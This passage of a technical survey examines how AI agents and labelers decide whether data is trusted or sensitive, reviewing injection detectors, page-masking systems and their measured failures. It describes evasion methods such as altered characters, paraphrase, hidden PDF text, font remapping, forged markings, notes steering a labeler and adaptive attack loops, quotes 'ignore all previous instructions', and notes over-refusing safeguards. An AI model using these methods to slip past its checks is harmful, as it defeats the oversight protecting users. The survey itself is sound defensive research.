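*CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025) tests a debate in which one model argues that a text is an injection, another argues that it is harmless, and a third decides. It compares this with a single model deciding alone. The attacks were 5,000 emails from a public contest in which people tried to hijack an email assistant. The harmless texts were 330 prompts with words that often appear in injections.

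| Model | Set-up | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | single model | 95.7% | 41.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | debate | 73.8% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.3 8B | single model | 59.8% | 9.4% |
| Llama 3.3 8B | debate | 14.9% | 5.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | single model | 17.4% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-mini | debate | 25.6% | 0.9% |

The debate reduced false alarms for two of the models, but those models also missed many more attacks. No set-up did well on both measures. These are small models. Wu and Maslowski also tuned the prompts on Gemma, so the other two models might do better with prompts tuned for them.

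### Scores change with the data

Detectors are often better at recognising one style of attack than others. In the DataFilter study, Wang and colleagues tested several defences on a model that followed most injections. PromptGuard, a small detector from Meta, cut the success rate of attacks using phrases like "ignore all previous instructions" from 69% to 38%. When the attacker simply stated the instruction, about 71% of attacks succeeded with or without PromptGuard. DataSentinel, another detector, stopped almost all attacks that began with a fake answer to the user's request, but 26% of plainly stated instructions still worked. DataFilter was more consistent, with attack success rates between 2.4% and 4.6% across six styles.

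Input length also affects how well detectors work. In the AgentWatcher study, a detector called PIGuard cut attack success on AgentDojo from 22% to between 6% and 8%. On long government reports, PIGuard reduced the success of direct attacks only from 86% to 80%, while AgentWatcher reduced it to 6%.

False alarms vary just as much. PIGuard is designed to avoid them, yet an agent using it completed only 8% of harmless tasks on a web benchmark, compared with 99% without it. On the AgentDojo benchmark, DataSentinel reduced task completion from 81% to 37% in the DataFilter study, but by only three percentage points in the AgentWatcher study. The studies used different agent models and may have set up the detector differently, so a company can't assume that either figure would apply to its own agent.

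Wang and colleagues also tried AgentWatcher on AgentDyn, a 2026 benchmark of shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks. No attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 48.3% of the harmless tasks. The researchers found some drop in completed tasks hard to avoid, because harmless instructions can look much like malicious ones. For this benchmark alone, they added a rule that the presence of another person's sensitive information does not by itself count as an injection, so the result doesn't show how well the original rules would transfer to new data.

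Injections are also rare in ordinary text. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) cites a crawl of 1.2 billion web addresses that found 15,300 injections, or about one in 78,000. At that rate, a detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless pages would raise about 78 false alarms for every page with an injection. Injections may be more common in the mailbox of someone attackers target.

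All of these tests used fixed attacks, and attackers who adapt their text to the detector succeed far more often.

### Why a clean result doesn't make text trusted

A detector finding nothing wrong with Lena's email isn't enough reason to label it trusted, because whether an instruction is malicious often depends on the user's task. "Send the contract to Omar" is a normal item if Nora asks the assistant to work through a to-do list, but following it would be a mistake if she only wants a summary. No attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against a version of DataFilter trained without seeing the user's task, but that version also deleted many harmless instructions. An integrity label stays with the data during later tasks, and a verdict reached for the original task may be wrong for those.

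Some attacks contain no instruction. In one of Seip and colleagues' tests, a user asks the agent to collect invoices from named suppliers. The mailbox also holds a fake invoice from acme-suppliers.com, while the real company uses acme-supplies.com. The agent can do what the user asked and still collect the fake one.

AgentWatcher mixes content and origin in one of its rules for agents that use tools. If the user asks the agent to read an email from Alice, the rule treats any instruction identified as coming from that email as harmless. This avoids false alarms when the user wants the agent to follow Alice's directions. But if Nora asks the assistant to read Lena's email, the rule could treat the hidden line about the salary file as harmless. The model also has to work out the source from short extracts, which may not include the sender's address.

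A detector can therefore add a warning to untrusted data, but a clean result is a poor reason to relabel the data as trusted. The same applies to filtered text. Under the join rule, the filter's output keeps the untrusted label of its input, and removing that label would be endorsement based on a model's judgement.

Detectors can still catch attacks that an origin label lets through. Suppose a stranger emails both Nora and Omar, and a hidden instruction in the email makes the assistant add a phishing link to a note for Omar. FIDES would allow the note because Omar is a permitted reader of the stranger's email, but a detector might notice the instruction to add the link. Wang and colleagues make a similar argument for AgentWatcher, pointing out that rules about data flow can't stop an attack that leaves the flow unchanged.

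### Origin in an email and on a screen

An email's origin is fairly easy to record because the sender's address arrives in its own field. Software can compare the address with a list of contacts and label the message without reading the body. It has to compare the whole address, since anyone can choose a familiar display name. Seip and colleagues ran ten difficult attacks against two of Anthropic's models with Anthropic's safety filters on. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten. Two succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, which both times sent a sales report to an impostor whose address resembled a colleague's.

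A genuine address shows who sent a message but not who wrote every word in it. If Omar forwards an email from a stranger, his address is genuine but the forwarded text comes from an outsider. Seip and colleagues therefore treat verifying a sender as separate from trusting the message body.

Origin is much harder to record for a computer-use agent, which works from screenshots and operates a mouse and keyboard. An agent that uses tools can learn what each tool does from the developer's description before it reads any outside data. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent on a website has no such separation, because it has to look at the page to find the buttons, and the same page may show text from strangers.

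*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu et al., 2026) gives the example of a shop owner who asks an agent to copy a customer review into a product's Description field. The page contains the editing form, the review and an advertisement. The shop's software supplies the field names, but a stranger wrote the review, and it could contain an instruction to paste it into the Title field instead. The paper's system protects the agent by separating trusted from untrusted parts of the page, but the paper assumes someone has already labelled every part correctly.

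### Untrusted Content Masking

Untrusted Content Masking (UCM) replaces the untrusted parts of a web page with placeholders before the agent sees it. In its main version, the site's owner labels those parts. When Nikolić and colleagues labelled GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit by hand, they needed only 15 to 30 rules per site.

If the owner provides no labels, a language model proposes them. It works from the page's Document Object Model (DOM), a tree of elements such as headings, links and images. Each element has a tag, and many have a class name, which the site's developers use to control its appearance. Comments often share a class name, so a model can recognise where they appear without reading them. The process has four steps:

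1. Software removes the visible text and replaces it with its length. In one example, a job title that contains a hidden instruction becomes a placeholder for 79 characters. The software also removes image descriptions and disguises web addresses that contain users' text.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 receives the remaining structure, a short description of the site and examples of untrusted content.
3. The model writes rules that match untrusted elements, such as everything with the class "post-content". The researchers then ask it in further rounds whether it has missed anything.
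4. Software applies the rules to the real page and hides every match.

Unlike a detector, UCM's labeler never reads text an attacker may have written. An attacker still controls a post's length, but could hardly use it to convey an instruction.

Nikolić and colleagues compared the model's rules with their own on the three sites. They report misses and false alarms as shares of all the element types that either they or the model marked. The following table converts their figures into more familiar error rates:

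| Site | Untrusted element types missed | Hidden element types that were trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Booking.com | 6.9% | 16.8% |
| Reddit | 0% | 0.7% |
| GitLab | 10.5% | 21.0% |

These rates count types of element, so if the model overlooks the type used for comments, it gets one miss even if the page has 200 comments. The scoring also gives full credit when the model marks only an element inside a region the researchers marked, which may be too generous if the region contains other text.

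Labelling even one untrusted field as trusted can remove the guarantee. The researchers planted attacks in GitLab issues and tested an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4. With correct labels, no attacks succeeded. When they deliberately labelled the issue description as trusted, about 6% succeeded, compared with 8% with only a written warning and 17% with no defence. The margins of error overlap, so UCM with one wrong label may be no safer than a warning.

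### Hiding everything by default

UCM shows anything its rules don't mention, so a forgotten rule can expose the agent to an attack. SA-CUA, which Seip and colleagues built, instead hides all the content inside a page or application and reveals only what its rules mark as trusted, with a few exceptions. Menus, toolbars and the browser's address bar stay visible. A forgotten rule in SA-CUA makes the agent less useful but doesn't expose it to an attack.

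SA-CUA also works with desktop applications, which have no DOM. It uses the accessibility tree, a description of the screen that operating systems provide for tools such as screen readers. The tree is often incomplete, which is another reason to hide content by default. A language model proposes the rules in four calls:

1. The model receives only the site's address and category, and describes who runs the site and where users can add content.
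2. It receives the tree with all text replaced by its length, and proposes rules that mark areas as trusted. One rule for the programming site Stack Overflow, for example, reveals the navigation bar at the top.
3. Software counts the elements that each rule covers, and the model revises the rules.
4. The model reads the real text and checks that the site's operator wrote everything each rule would reveal. This audit can delete a rule but can't add one.

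Ordinary software then applies the rules to each new screen. It discards most rules that would reveal more than half of a page. If the same text appears in both a trusted and an untrusted element, it hides both, because an attacker may have got the site to repeat a post in a trusted element.

Seip and colleagues tested the labels on 160 hand-labelled screen captures containing 20,744 elements. They compared SA-CUA with UCM on the 115 captures from websites, using two models to propose the rules. "Limited values" in the table are items such as prices, dates and counts that are too short to contain an instruction.

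| Model | Method | Untrusted free text left visible | Untrusted limited values left visible | Trusted elements hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | SA-CUA | 0% | 7.4% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | UCM | 44.1% | 93.5% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | SA-CUA | 0% | 6.3% | 56.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | UCM | 36.7% | 94.9% | 4.7% |

With both models, SA-CUA also left no untrusted free text visible on the full set of 160 captures, but it hid between 62% and 77% of the trusted elements. This is a serious drawback, since an agent can't easily use a button it can't see, and SA-CUA completes fewer harmless tasks than an unprotected agent. The stronger model hid fewer trusted elements, so better models may make this kind of labelling more practical without making it less safe.

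### Why UCM did so much worse in the second test

UCM missed at most 10.5% of untrusted element types in its developers' test, but between 36.7% and 44.1% of untrusted free text in the SA-CUA test. Part of the gap may come from the definition of "untrusted". Seip and colleagues count as untrusted anything that someone other than the site's operator can change, including the number of open issues or the time of a post. UCM instructs the model to leave scores and counts visible, so it was bound to do badly on limited values like these.

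The definition probably explains less of the gap for free text, because that column leaves those values out. It could still matter in some cases. For example, Nikolić and colleagues treat official product listings as trusted, but under the broader definition a listing is untrusted if an outside seller can edit it.

Seip and colleagues also used different models and more websites than UCM's developers did, and counted each element separately, so one missing rule for comments could produce dozens of misses. They also had to match UCM's rules to the accessibility tree by position on the screen. UCM's error rate on a new site could therefore be well below 37%, but its developers' own test found misses on two of three sites.

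### How far to trust the zero

SA-CUA left none of about 6,500 untrusted free-text elements visible, but elements on the same page are not independent tests. Of the 160 captures, 23 repeat a page with its cookie banner showing, which leaves 137. Even if those 137 were independent, finding no leaks in them would be compatible with a leak on about 2% of screens.

The rules also have to match the type of page. SA-CUA stores a set of rules for each type, so one Reddit post can use the rules written for another. In a test, reusing rules on other pages of the same type leaked no free text. When the researchers applied rules from a different type of page on the same site, 4.8% of the untrusted free text became visible. The same could happen if a site redesigned a page without changing its address.

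The audit is the only call in which the model reads text that an attacker may have written. Seip and colleagues consider this safe because the audit can only remove trust. But an attacker might persuade the model to keep a rule that it should delete. This would matter because, without the audit, GPT-5.6-Luna's rules left six untrusted free-text elements visible.

SA-CUA also has an option to reveal untrusted values that fully match one of 24 fixed patterns, such as a price or a date. With this option on, about 60% of untrusted limited values are visible. A price can't contain an instruction, but an outsider can still set a false price. Seip and colleagues themselves argue against relying on limited answers alone, because a single yes or no can steer an agent the wrong way.

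## How crafted content changes a label

Most of the error rates so far come from text whose authors weren't trying to fool the labeler. Three kinds of attacker might try, and each wants a different mistake:

| Attacker | Text they control | Label they want | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider posing as a recruiter | the emails they send | trusted, or harmless | the assistant follows a hidden instruction |
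| An employee leaving for a competitor | files they can open and edit | public | the gate lets the files out |
| A saboteur | emails, shared files, web forms | secret | the gate blocks ordinary work |

Researchers have published very few attacks on sensitivity classifiers or DLP models. The closest evidence is a set of stress tests OpenAI ran on Privacy Filter. Most other figures in this section come from prompt-injection detectors, news classifiers and detectors of AI-written text, so applying them to sensitivity labels is an inference.

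### Altered spelling and encoding

An attacker can alter the characters in a text but keep it readable, for example by adding spaces, inserting invisible characters or using look-alike letters from another alphabet. *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026), a survey of prompt-injection methods, explains that this exploits a gap between what a defence inspects and what the model can read. A detector trained on plain English may miss an altered instruction that the agent's model still understands.

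Rules are the most fragile, since one unexpected character can stop a regex from matching. Small classifiers fail because they process text as tokens, and a Cyrillic letter inside an English word turns a common token into rare ones. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) measured this on a detector of AI-written text that had caught every unaltered sample. The detector missed 13% of samples after about 14 character swaps per text and 41% after about 60, and further swaps made no difference.

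OpenAI tested Privacy Filter on personal data and secrets in unusual formats:

| Change | Examples | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra or unusual spacing | 270 | 63% | 70% |
| Digits written as words | 156 | 67% | 72% |
| Phonetic alphabet | 115 | 69% | 27% |
| Line breaks inside the item | 219 | 81% | 45% |
| Look-alike symbols | 247 | 91% | 82% |
| "At" and "dot" written out | 85 | 98% | 56% |

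OpenAI doesn't report results for the same examples in their normal format, so the table doesn't show how much recall each change cost.

Larger models can still read text after many of these changes. *PIIGuard* (2026) tested simple character substitutions as one way to stop models from harvesting contact details on web pages. The substitutions never stopped GPT-5.4-nano, and they stopped GPT-5.4-mini at most 30% of the time. This helps if a large model does the labelling. But if a small detector guards a large model, the large model may follow an instruction that the detector couldn't read.

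Software can undo some changes before labelling, by deleting invisible characters and replacing look-alike letters with ordinary ones. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested this on nine detectors of AI-written text. Cleaning restored detection fully when the text contained invisible characters, and to at least 86% of its normal level when it contained look-alike letters. When the text contained odd spacing, detection recovered to between 0% and 92% of normal, depending on the detector. An extra cleaning step raised this to between 90% and 100%, but it also made one detector raise more false alarms on ordinary human writing. This cleaning should also help labelling by rules, but it wouldn't turn spelled-out numbers such as "two six eight" back into digits.

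### Paraphrase

An insider can also evade a keyword rule by rewording the content without changing the facts. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) describes rule-based inspection as easy to evade by rewording or jargon, and models that judge meaning as more prone to false alarms.

Small classifiers vary widely in how well they detect altered prompt injections. Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, altered 476 injections using two sets of methods. One set changed characters throughout the text. The other found the words that most influenced a classifier and replaced them with synonyms or misspellings. The table shows the average share of altered injections that each classifier labeled harmless.

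| Detector | Altered characters | Altered words |
|---|---|---|
| Vijil | 88% | 15% |
| Protect AI, version 1 | 77% | 95% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 72% | 63% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 70% | 3% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 20% | 68% |

No detector did well in both columns. The second version of Protect AI's detector handled altered characters much better than the first, but it still let through two-thirds of the injections with altered words. The figures may include some injections that a detector would have missed even without the alterations, and some that had become too garbled for a model to follow.

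Rewriting a text can still mislead a large language model, although synonyms should matter less to one. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) used language models to rewrite texts so that other language models misclassified them, while the texts still read naturally and kept a similar meaning. The rewrites also worked on models that weren't used to create them. Developers can add paraphrased attacks to a detector's training data, as *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) does, but the detector then learns mainly the kinds of rewriting in that data.

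An insider can also use a code agreed in advance. If two people have agreed that "the northern parcel" means the Leeds office, no amount of training will let a labeler detect the real subject from an email about the parcel, because the text contains no sign of it.

### Sensitive facts split across passages

A text can reveal something that no single passage states. *SoK: Semantic Privacy in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that readers can often infer private attributes from scattered clues even after software has removed the names and numbers. An insider could deliberately scatter clues this way by naming the Leeds office in one document and giving the closing date in another.

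Rules and models that examine one file at a time miss such a split. The join doesn't correct the mistake, because it can only preserve a restriction that at least one input already has. If the labeler marks both files public, the agent's context gets the label everyone ∩ everyone = everyone, although the two files together reveal the closure.

Splitting can work within a single document if the labeler can't connect distant passages. Privacy Filter had this problem when a conversation gave an account number a code name long before the number appeared. OpenAI suggests that such cases were rare in the training data, but the model's design also sets a limit. In each of its eight layers, a token can draw on only the 128 tokens on either side, so text more than 8 × 128 = 1,024 tokens away can't affect how the model scores it. An attacker could add filler to push related passages beyond that distance.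 A general-purpose language model that reads the whole document doesn't have this limit, but how often deliberate splitting fools one is unknown because the available tests used naturally scattered facts.

### Text addressed to the labeler

Unlike a regex, a language model can also follow instructions in the document it is supposed to classify. *Prompt-in-Content Attacks* (2025) traces this weakness to the lack of a boundary between the developer's instructions and the user's document.

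The best recent measurements come from Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*. They asked models to sort news articles into four topics, then added a note to each article. One version of the note falsely claimed that editors had already verified a different topic, and a second version also said that this label was certain. They tested three general language models and two "decision models", which only choose among given options. The table shows how often the label changed to the topic named in the note.

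| Model | False note | Note claiming certainty | Note claiming certainty, with protective rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 63% | 100% | 3% or 33% |
| Kimi K3 | 31% | 100% | 2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 28% | 100% | 2% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 1% | 76% | 0% |
| Jev 1.14 | 10% | 15% | 3% |

The protective rules placed the article between two markers and told the model to treat everything between them as data. On GPT-6 Luna, the rules cut the rate to 3% when they were in the system message, the part of a request reserved for the developer's instructions, but left it at 33% when they came after the question. An attacker who knew the markers and forged the closing one succeeded 4% of the time against the rules in the system message and 89% of the time against the rules after the question. On the three general models, a brief warning not to follow instructions in the article lowered the false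 note's success rate by 13 to 22 percentage points, but the note claiming certainty still worked at least 99% of the time.

Yao and colleagues also tested a common safeguard, which sends a document to a person when the model's confidence is low. They set the cutoff so that about 5% of unaltered articles would go to review. Because models are nearly certain about most ordinary articles, this cutoff catches only very unsure answers. On the general models, the safeguard missed between 36% and 73% of the labels changed by the first note. It missed between 95% and 100% of those changed by the second note, which made the models confident in the wrong answer. Asking another of the three general models didn't help, because it chose the attacker's label at least 99% of the time.

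These tests used news topics, and Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash ran with reasoning turned off. A model that reasons about whether a salary file is confidential might be harder to fool.

An earlier study, Pandey and Bhujang's *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), tested a decision closer to security labelling by asking GPT-4o mini to label entries in a security log. Attackers partly write such logs because the system records what they send. When 120 malicious entries included a false claim of authority, the model labelled 68% of them benign. Marking each field and telling the model that the contents were untrusted reduced this to 15%. When the researchers also restricted the answer to a fixed set of labels, the rate rose to 33%. This restriction can't stop the attack because the label the attacker wants is one of the permitted answers.

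In the closest test for personal data, OpenAI surrounded real-looking items with false descriptions, such as calling an account number a series of dice rolls. Privacy Filter's recall on these 178 examples was 69%. The filter only tags words and doesn't follow instructions, so the test measures how much misleading context affects its tagging.

### Text that people can't see

A person checking a document usually looks at the displayed page, while a model labeling it often receives text extracted from the file. In a PDF, an attacker can make the two differ by placing words outside the page, making them tiny, or printing them in white on white. The model reads these words, but a reviewer who opens the file sees nothing unusual.

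For *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) built 29,322 synthetic PDFs, a third of them with hidden instructions, and tested detectors on 2,919 of them. PromptGuard received only the extracted text and caught 25% of the injected files. Its input included the hidden words, but extraction had removed the evidence that they were invisible. A rule-based detector did better, with an F1 of 0.62 against PromptGuard's 0.39. The best credible detector combined the text with features of the PDF, such as text colour and position. It missed 2 of 973 injected files and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless ones.

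That 4% false-alarm rate would be a problem in an ordinary archive. If one PDF in 1,000 contained a hidden instruction, only about 2% of flagged files would be real attacks. The detector also did poorly on some hiding methods that weren't in its training data. When instructions were hidden in an acrostic, it scored the injected file higher than its harmless counterpart only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The study didn't test attackers who adapt to the detector.

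An altered font can also make the text on screen differ from the character codes in the file. A font file specifies which shape to draw for each code, and an attacker can change those pairings so that the code for "3" appears as "a". *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used this to hide instructions that made models from 2025 or earlier pass an attacker's message to the user. Depending on the message, the attacks succeeded 63% or 70% of the time in PDFs, and 20% or 47% in web pages.

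Nobody in these studies tried to change a sensitivity label, but an insider could use the font trick to do so. A PDF could display the salary table to its recipient while its extracted text reads as something harmless. Both the model and a regex run on the extracted text would miss the table. A defence would have to compare the extracted text with what optical character recognition reads from an image of the page. Thienpreecha and Subramanian point out that checking only one isn't enough, because the attacker can hide content in the other.

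### Forged and deleted markings

An insider who wants a file labelled public can delete the word "Confidential" from its header. A keyword rule then has nothing to match. A trained classifier may also become less accurate if it learned to rely on markings, as the one tested on diplomatic cables did. The insider would also have the advantage of choosing which files to remove markings from.

Someone can forge a marking, for example by adding "Approved for public release" to a salary file. Most classification rules would ignore the phrase unless an administrator had written an exception for it. A language model might label the file public, because such markings are usually true and it has no way to check who added this one.

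No published test measures how often a forged classification marking makes a sensitivity labeler choose the wrong label. The false editors' note in Yao and colleagues' study is a close equivalent, since it says that someone with authority has already chosen the label. It changed between 28% and 63% of the general models' labels, although it contained no command. The false claims of authority in the security logs worked similarly. Both results suggest that a labeler shouldn't treat a marking in the text as proof of the correct label, but models may respond differently to a formal classification header.

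### Making harmless data look secret

A saboteur wants the opposite error. Yao and colleagues' results are relevant here too, because they chose the attacker's topic at random from the wrong answers. In a second test, on film reviews, the notes flipped labels both from positive to negative and from negative to positive. Nothing in these tests suggests that an attacker can push a label in only one direction. A sensitivity labeler told to be cautious might even be easier to push towards "secret" than towards "public", though nobody has measured this.

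An attacker may be able to change how a file is handled just by making the model fail to label it. *Prompt-in-Content Attacks* lists refusals and fake error messages among the effects of text planted in a document. If a gate treats every unlabelled file as secret, such a failure has the same effect as a secret label.

Rules are at least as easy to abuse in this way. A made-up number that passes the checksum will always trigger a card rule if it appears beside the right keyword, and the word "confidential" will always trigger a rule that looks for it. Privacy Filter also raises false alarms that someone could exploit. In the phonetic-alphabet test, only 27% of its flags were correct, partly because words such as "Charlie" and "Oscar" look like names. OpenAI warns that the filter can also mark random-looking strings, placeholders and sample passwords as secrets.

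A restriction carries over to everything an agent does later in the same session, so a saboteur may be able to stall Nora's assistant with just one email that gets labelled as more sensitive than it is.

### Why a fixed test set overstates security

Suppose a labeler correctly handles 99% of the attacks in a test. An attacker who tries 100 versions of an attack, each with an independent 1% chance of passing, will get at least one through with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, but a capable attacker learns from each failure and can find a working version much faster.

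Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, showed how large the difference can be. They took 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get around a model's safety rules. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers used several kinds of automated attack that follow the same basic loop:

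1. Propose a set of candidate texts.
2. Run them against the defence and score the results.
3. Keep the most promising ones.
4. Use them to produce better candidates, and repeat.

The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. One model trained to resist injection followed 2% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but 96% of the adaptive attacks. Among the detectors, PromptGuard, Protect AI's detector and Google's Model Armor failed against more than 90% of attacks, and PIGuard failed against 71%. Many successful injections looked like routine company procedures, so a detector couldn't flag them without also flagging much ordinary text.

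In an online competition, more than 500 human attackers collectively succeeded in all of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

The attack on DataSentinel is especially relevant to labelers because the protected model was classifying text. The attackers got a model assigned to judge sentiment to detect spam instead, and got a model assigned to detect spam to judge sentiment. Their text redefined the task without any obvious command, and DataSentinel never flagged it.

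The same thing happened earlier with defences against inputs designed to fool machine-learning models. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences, even though the developers had tried to test them against attackers who adapt to the defence.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large amounts of computing power and, for attacks on detectors, the confidence score after each attempt. An outsider emailing Nora would normally get much less feedback, but could practise on a similar system. Hackett and colleagues used one public detector to find the most influential words in each injection, then changed those words to attack Azure Prompt Shield. With one method, the share of injections that got past Prompt Shield rose from 63% to 72%.

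An insider may get feedback from the labels themselves, because many office programs let an employee save a file, see which label it receives, edit the text and try again. This makes the insider's position closer to that of Nasr and colleagues' attackers, unless the company limits or monitors repeated relabelling.

A short test can also make a defence look safer than it is. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) had an automated attacker make ten attempts per round to extract three secrets from a model's instructions. One defence, which repeated its security rules at the start and end of the prompt, leaked only minor fragments in 25 rounds but revealed the secrets at round 277. Another, which combined regexes with a language model that screened incoming messages, failed at round 39. Several of the researchers work for Swept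 AI, which sells security testing.

A fixed rule that blocked any reply containing text from the instructions had no recorded leaks in 15,000 attacks. This result is weaker than it looks, because the scoring also searched for exact text from the instructions. A reply that encoded a secret or spelled it out letter by letter would have got past the rule and still been counted as safe. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The rule did resist persuasion, unlike the defences that relied on a model.

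### How much better newer models are

Attacks that worked on older models can fail on newer ones. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulator from older research, and it predicted that blunt commands to ignore previous instructions would make a model label 92% of malicious log entries benign. GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, labeled none of them benign. In the computer-use tests described earlier, Claude Opus 5, with Anthropic's safety filters on, resisted all ten difficult attacks.

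Models also differ in how long they resist attack. In Deep and colleagues' tests with no added defence, GPT-5.4 revealed all the secrets within 10 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its worst leak. But each model played both attacker and defender, so Claude may have lasted longer partly because it was a less effective attacker.

A newer model isn't necessarily a safer labeler. In Yao and colleagues' study, GPT-6 Luna changed its label more often than any other model when it read the simple false note. Adding a few lines of protective rules to the system message sharply reduced the stronger note's success rate on the three general models, to between 1% and 3%. That test used fixed notes, though. The researchers also ran an automated search for better attack texts, but only without the rules. At least 98% of the search's attempts on those models both changed the label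 and escaped the confidence check.

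## The circularity of a model setting limits on models

When a model writes the labels, a policy gate depends on the kind of judgement it was there to replace. That looks circular, but the charge combines four problems that need different answers:

- The labeler and the agent may share blind spots, so both fail on the same text.
- The author of a text can influence the model that judges it.
- A model that writes lists of permitted readers is making policy, perhaps without anyone having given it the authority.
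- A model has to read data to classify it, so the exposure comes before the label.

### Shared blind spots

Suppose the agent's model follows 10% of injected instructions, and the labeler marks 10% of the emails containing them as trusted. An attack works only if both fail on the same email. For two failures with the same rate p and correlation r,

joint miss = p² + r·p(1 − p).

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The second is the extra overlap that arises because the same emails are hard for both models. With p = 10%, the correlation makes a large difference:

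| Correlation r | Attacks that get past both | Share of the agent's failures that the labeler also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 32.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

Two recent studies found average correlations between models of roughly 0.25 to 0.4, though neither tested security labels. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open models judge whether claims were true. The correlation between two models' errors on false claims averaged 0.25 when the models answered yes or no without reasoning first, and 0.28 when simple classifiers judged the claims from the models' internal activity. With these classifiers, the second model disagreed with only about 40% of the more accurate model's errors, so checking for disagreement would miss the other 60%.

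Using a labeler from a different developer may help only slightly. With the same classifiers, the correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. The share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. The formula explains why the gain is small. At p = 10%, lowering r from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the joint miss rate from 4.2% to 3.3%, while halving both miss rates and leaving r at 0.36 reduces it to 2%.

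Models from different companies can also make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to have more strongly correlated errors.

Adding more models to a vote soon stops helping. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which by a standard formula makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, though nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. The "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people,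 so some of the errors may be reasonable minority readings, but the shortfall was far larger than the difficulty of the questions could explain. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model reached 90.5%.

These correlations were measured on ordinary questions, but an attacker can look for text that makes both models err, like the note claiming certainty in the news-labelling tests. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) describes how the average correlation can fall even as wrong majorities become more common, because the models fail together on one vulnerable group of items. A low correlation on a company's normal files is therefore weak evidence that the models will err independently on files crafted to mislead them.

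Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, stacked seven safeguards around older models and attacked the whole stack. Multiplying the miss rates of the individual safeguards gave estimates that were too optimistic wherever the data were precise enough to tell. The stack also refused 83% of a set of harmless requests, compared with a predicted 60%.

### When the labeler and the agent are the same model

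A direct test would run the same agent with two labelers in turn, one using the agent's own model and the other an equally accurate model from elsewhere, and count the attacks that get past both the labeler and the agent in each case. No published study appears to have done this. Even when one model does both jobs, the correlation between its failures in each might be well below 1, because labeling an email and working through it are different tasks.

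The closest evidence is from *AIRGuard* (2026), a system that checks an agent's actions as it runs. Putting the security policy in the agent's own prompt reduced attack success from 22% to 17%, while a separate guard reduced it to 4% but also blocked some harmless actions. This supports moving enforcement out of the agent, but it doesn't isolate the effect of using the same model, because the guard differs from the prompt in many other ways.

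Two different models can also make the same mistake because they lack the same information. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, asked two leading models whether database queries broke a US tax rule on meal expenses. Half of the queries did, and no setting scored above 50%. GPT-5.5 did best only by rejecting every query. DAPLab's explanation is that the models had the query and its results but couldn't trace which records had produced each result. DAPLab is promoting its own rule-based alternative and tried only ten queries per setting, but its explanation applies to labelers too. If the labeler and the agent both receive an email without its sender's address, using models from different developers won't supply the missing address.

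Using the same model in two roles does little harm if the protection doesn't depend on its judgements in those roles differing. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, built an agent that uses one model both to plan and to read untrusted text in an isolated conversation. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Its labels came from the data's source and ordinary code enforced them, so the model never had to recognise an attack.

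### Text that influences its own label

Declassification and endorsement deliberately relax a label. An attacker who can steer either one doesn't need to defeat the gate. Zdancewic and Myers (2001), in *Robust Declassification*, introduced a condition that rules this out for confidential data. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, applied it to programs such as this one:

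`if x then y := declassify(z)`

Here z is secret and anyone can read y. An attacker who can change x controls whether the program releases the secret, and one who can change z, for instance by getting another secret copied into it, controls what the program releases. The declassification is robust only if the attacker can change neither x nor z.

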